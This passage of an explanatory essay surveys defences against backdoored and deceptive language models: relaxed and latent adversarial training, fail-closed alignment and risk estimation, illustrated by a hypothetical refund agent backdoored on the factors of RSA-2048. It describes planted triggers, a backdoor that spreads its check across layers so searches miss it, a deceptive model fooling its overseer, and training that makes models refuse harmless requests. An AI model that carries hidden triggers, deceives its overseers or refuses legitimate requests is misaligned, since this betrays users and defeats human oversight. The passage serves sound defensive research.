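Developers who cannot produce the trigger can still examine the model's internal states, since whatever connects the trigger to the bad behaviour must be somewhere in the network. To pay only when a message contains the factors of RSA-2048, the refund agent has to check every message for them. Part of that check should run even on ordinary requests, where developers can observe it.

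In Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, which develops a proposal by Christiano, the adversary can describe an input that would make the model fail instead of having to write it. The description, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input, might be "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the model, judges whether it would misbehave on an input that fits the description, and penalises it accordingly.

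Christiano required that the adversary find it easy to describe a failure if one exists, and that a good model be able to avoid misbehaving under any permitted description. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the agent steal", which would make every model fail because they assume the failure.

Hubinger preferred to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is then based on

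P(the condition arises in deployment) × P(the model misbehaves, given that condition).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will send the refund agent the factors during its working life, and the agent would almost certainly pay if they did. The product of these two probabilities is about 0.001. If the input is instead defined as "an input that makes the agent steal", the probability that the agent steals after receiving it is 1 by definition. But if the agent is sound, the probability of it receiving such an input is close to zero, so the product is too.

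Estimating the second probability is the hard part, because nobody can write the messages needed to test the agent. The overseer has to estimate it from the network itself, so it needs tools for understanding networks that still work when a model's internal structure is misleading.

The overseer also has to be capable enough to understand the model. Hubinger proposed building it from the model itself, with people involved at least at the beginning, but a deceptive model could then approve its own behaviour. He suggested using an earlier version that developers still trust. If that version detected a problem, developers could find where in training the problem began and retrain from just before that point. This works only if a model can't become good enough at deception between checks to fool the overseer.

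Hubinger's post is a research plan and reports no experiments with the method. AuditBench gives some idea of how well the available tools can read a model's internal states. On the models easiest to audit, five such tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, partly because noisy tools can give an auditor false leads.

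Reading internal states did help in some cases. One model had a planted scepticism about laws that regulate AI. On one version of it, an auditor using ordinary conversation identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits, and in eight when it could also see a breakdown of the model's internal activity into recognisable topics. But two tools that used only the model's text succeeded in 15. Reading internal states is still far from providing the dependable judgement that Hubinger's overseer needs.

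### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training does not require understanding how the network works. It changes the activations in one of the model's hidden layers during training and teaches the model to behave well despite those changes.

Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into the activity of a chosen hidden layer, and let g be the part that turns this activity into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise

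min_θ Σ_i max ℓ( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is all the weights in f and g. This is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that the search changes the hidden layer by δ_i, of size at most ε, instead of changing the input.

Suppose the refund agent pays whenever one number in its hidden layer exceeds 1. This number is 0 for ordinary messages and 10 for messages that contain the factors of RSA-2048. Developers will never raise it by searching over messages, but if they search over hidden states, they only have to add a little more than 1 to make the agent pay on an ordinary request. They can then train the agent not to pay in that state, without knowing the trigger.

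Casper and colleagues tested the method by planting triggers in models, then training them further on clean data without those triggers. They compared adversarial changes to the hidden layer with adversarial changes to the input and with random changes to the hidden layer. They also tested the models on types of attack that had not appeared in training.

Eight triggers were planted in an image classifier. Four were small patches added to a picture, and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. Success was measured by the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and on altered ones. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for the patches. For the natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. That is discouraging for the refund agent, whose trigger might well be an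 ordinary feature of a customer's message.

The gains were also small for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on the Redwood team's injury snippets, and the advantage was 1.1% on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written and 1.0% on planted triggers. In some experiments with a text-generating language model, both latent and ordinary adversarial training made the model more responsive to its planted trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. So searching internal states can also leave the real failure in place or make it worse.

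*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a more directed version. Casper and colleagues had looked for any change that increased the model's error, whereas this version looks for changes that produce a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and trains the model to resist them. Its developers combined it with existing training methods to make models resist jailbreaks and forget harmful knowledge, and to remove planted triggers.

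For the refund agent, this would mean searching for the internal change that makes an unauthorised payment most likely. Developers would have to know which behaviour they feared, but not when it would occur.

### What robustness costs

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used six kinds of jailbreak to compare latent adversarial training with their own method on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For three of the six kinds, a program searched for prompts that worked against each defended model, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks.

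Their own method also changes internal states, but it removes particular features instead of adding a limited disturbance. It finds a feature that the model relies on to refuse harmful requests, switches it off, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next such feature and switches off both. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse.

The table gives averages over the five models. The harmless requests in the third column resemble harmful ones, while those in the last column are everyday instructions.

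| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | Everyday requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

Both methods stopped most attacks, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. However, after latent adversarial training, the models refused nearly two-fifths of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and one model, Llama2-7B, answered only 10% of them. If the refund agent changed in the same way, customers with valid but unusual claims would suffer most.

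Coalson and Hong's method refused fewer harmless requests, but the comparison favours it because its training included 200 other prompts from the same collection as the 50 in the test. One type of attack succeeded against Gemma2-9B 21.5% of the time after training with their method, but never after latent adversarial training.

These results concern jailbreaks, where someone tries to get a harmful answer and the model should recognise the request as harmful. The main comparison did not include models with hidden triggers. It is therefore good evidence that changing a model's internal states can protect it against attacks missing from its training, but weak evidence that this removes a rule like the one about RSA-2048.

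### States that no input can produce

A search can create some hidden states that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as the source of the method's strength, because it lets the search find failures whose triggers testers don't have. But developers may also be training the model to handle situations that can't occur, which can use up some of its capacity and may make it refuse too much.

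Developers also have to choose the bound ε, and the refund agent's trigger shows why no value is clearly right. If ε is 2, the search can raise the hidden number from 0 to 2 and cause a payment. Training should cut the connection between that number and the payment, but it could instead raise the threshold for paying from 1 to 3. The agent would then withstand every change within the bound, but the real trigger, which raises the number to 10, would still work.

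Setting ε to 12 would reveal the remaining failure, but a change that large might also turn the agent's internal representation of an invalid claim into that of a valid one. In that case the agent should pay, and training it to refuse would teach it to turn away honest customers. People can check whether an altered picture or message still has the right label, but nobody can tell from thousands of altered numbers in a hidden layer whether the customer deserves a refund.

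Casper and colleagues handled this by trying several bounds and layers and comparing the results. They also kept the altered numbers within the range that ordinary inputs produced, to reduce the risk of reaching irrelevant states. Developers can tune these choices on triggers they planted themselves, but they can't check whether the same settings would remove a trigger they don't know about. A network could spread the check for its trigger over many numbers and layers, so that activating it would take a much larger change.

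### Estimating the risk without finding the input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is trying to estimate the probability that a model's output will be catastrophic, without having to find an input that causes this. Its method starts from a mathematical description of the range of possible inputs and estimates the range of activity these inputs would cause in the network's first layer. It uses that result to estimate the activity in the next layer, and continues through the network until it can estimate the probability of a catastrophic output.

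Suppose the refund agent makes the payment only when 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is strongly active in 1% of requests. If the features are independent, the probability of a payment is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Developers could calculate this from ordinary requests without seeing all 20 features active together. But if the features tend to occur together, the probability could be as high as 1%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the method describes the correlations between features.

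Even a rough estimate might distinguish a harmless agent from a deceptive one, because a harmless agent would almost never produce a complicated harmful plan by accident, while a deceptive one would do so whenever it mistook a test for real use. Developers could then train the agent to lower the estimated probability of such a plan, which would be a form of relaxed adversarial training.

In Alignment Research Center experiments so far, these methods have not done better than importance sampling. The calculation also needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and the researchers do not yet know how to build one that catches nearly all catastrophes and still lets the model be useful. The estimate may also be wrong if the inputs in deployment fall outside the assumed range. For example, if an agent would cause a catastrophe only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, and the developer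 left those factors out of the description of possible messages, the estimated risk would be too low.
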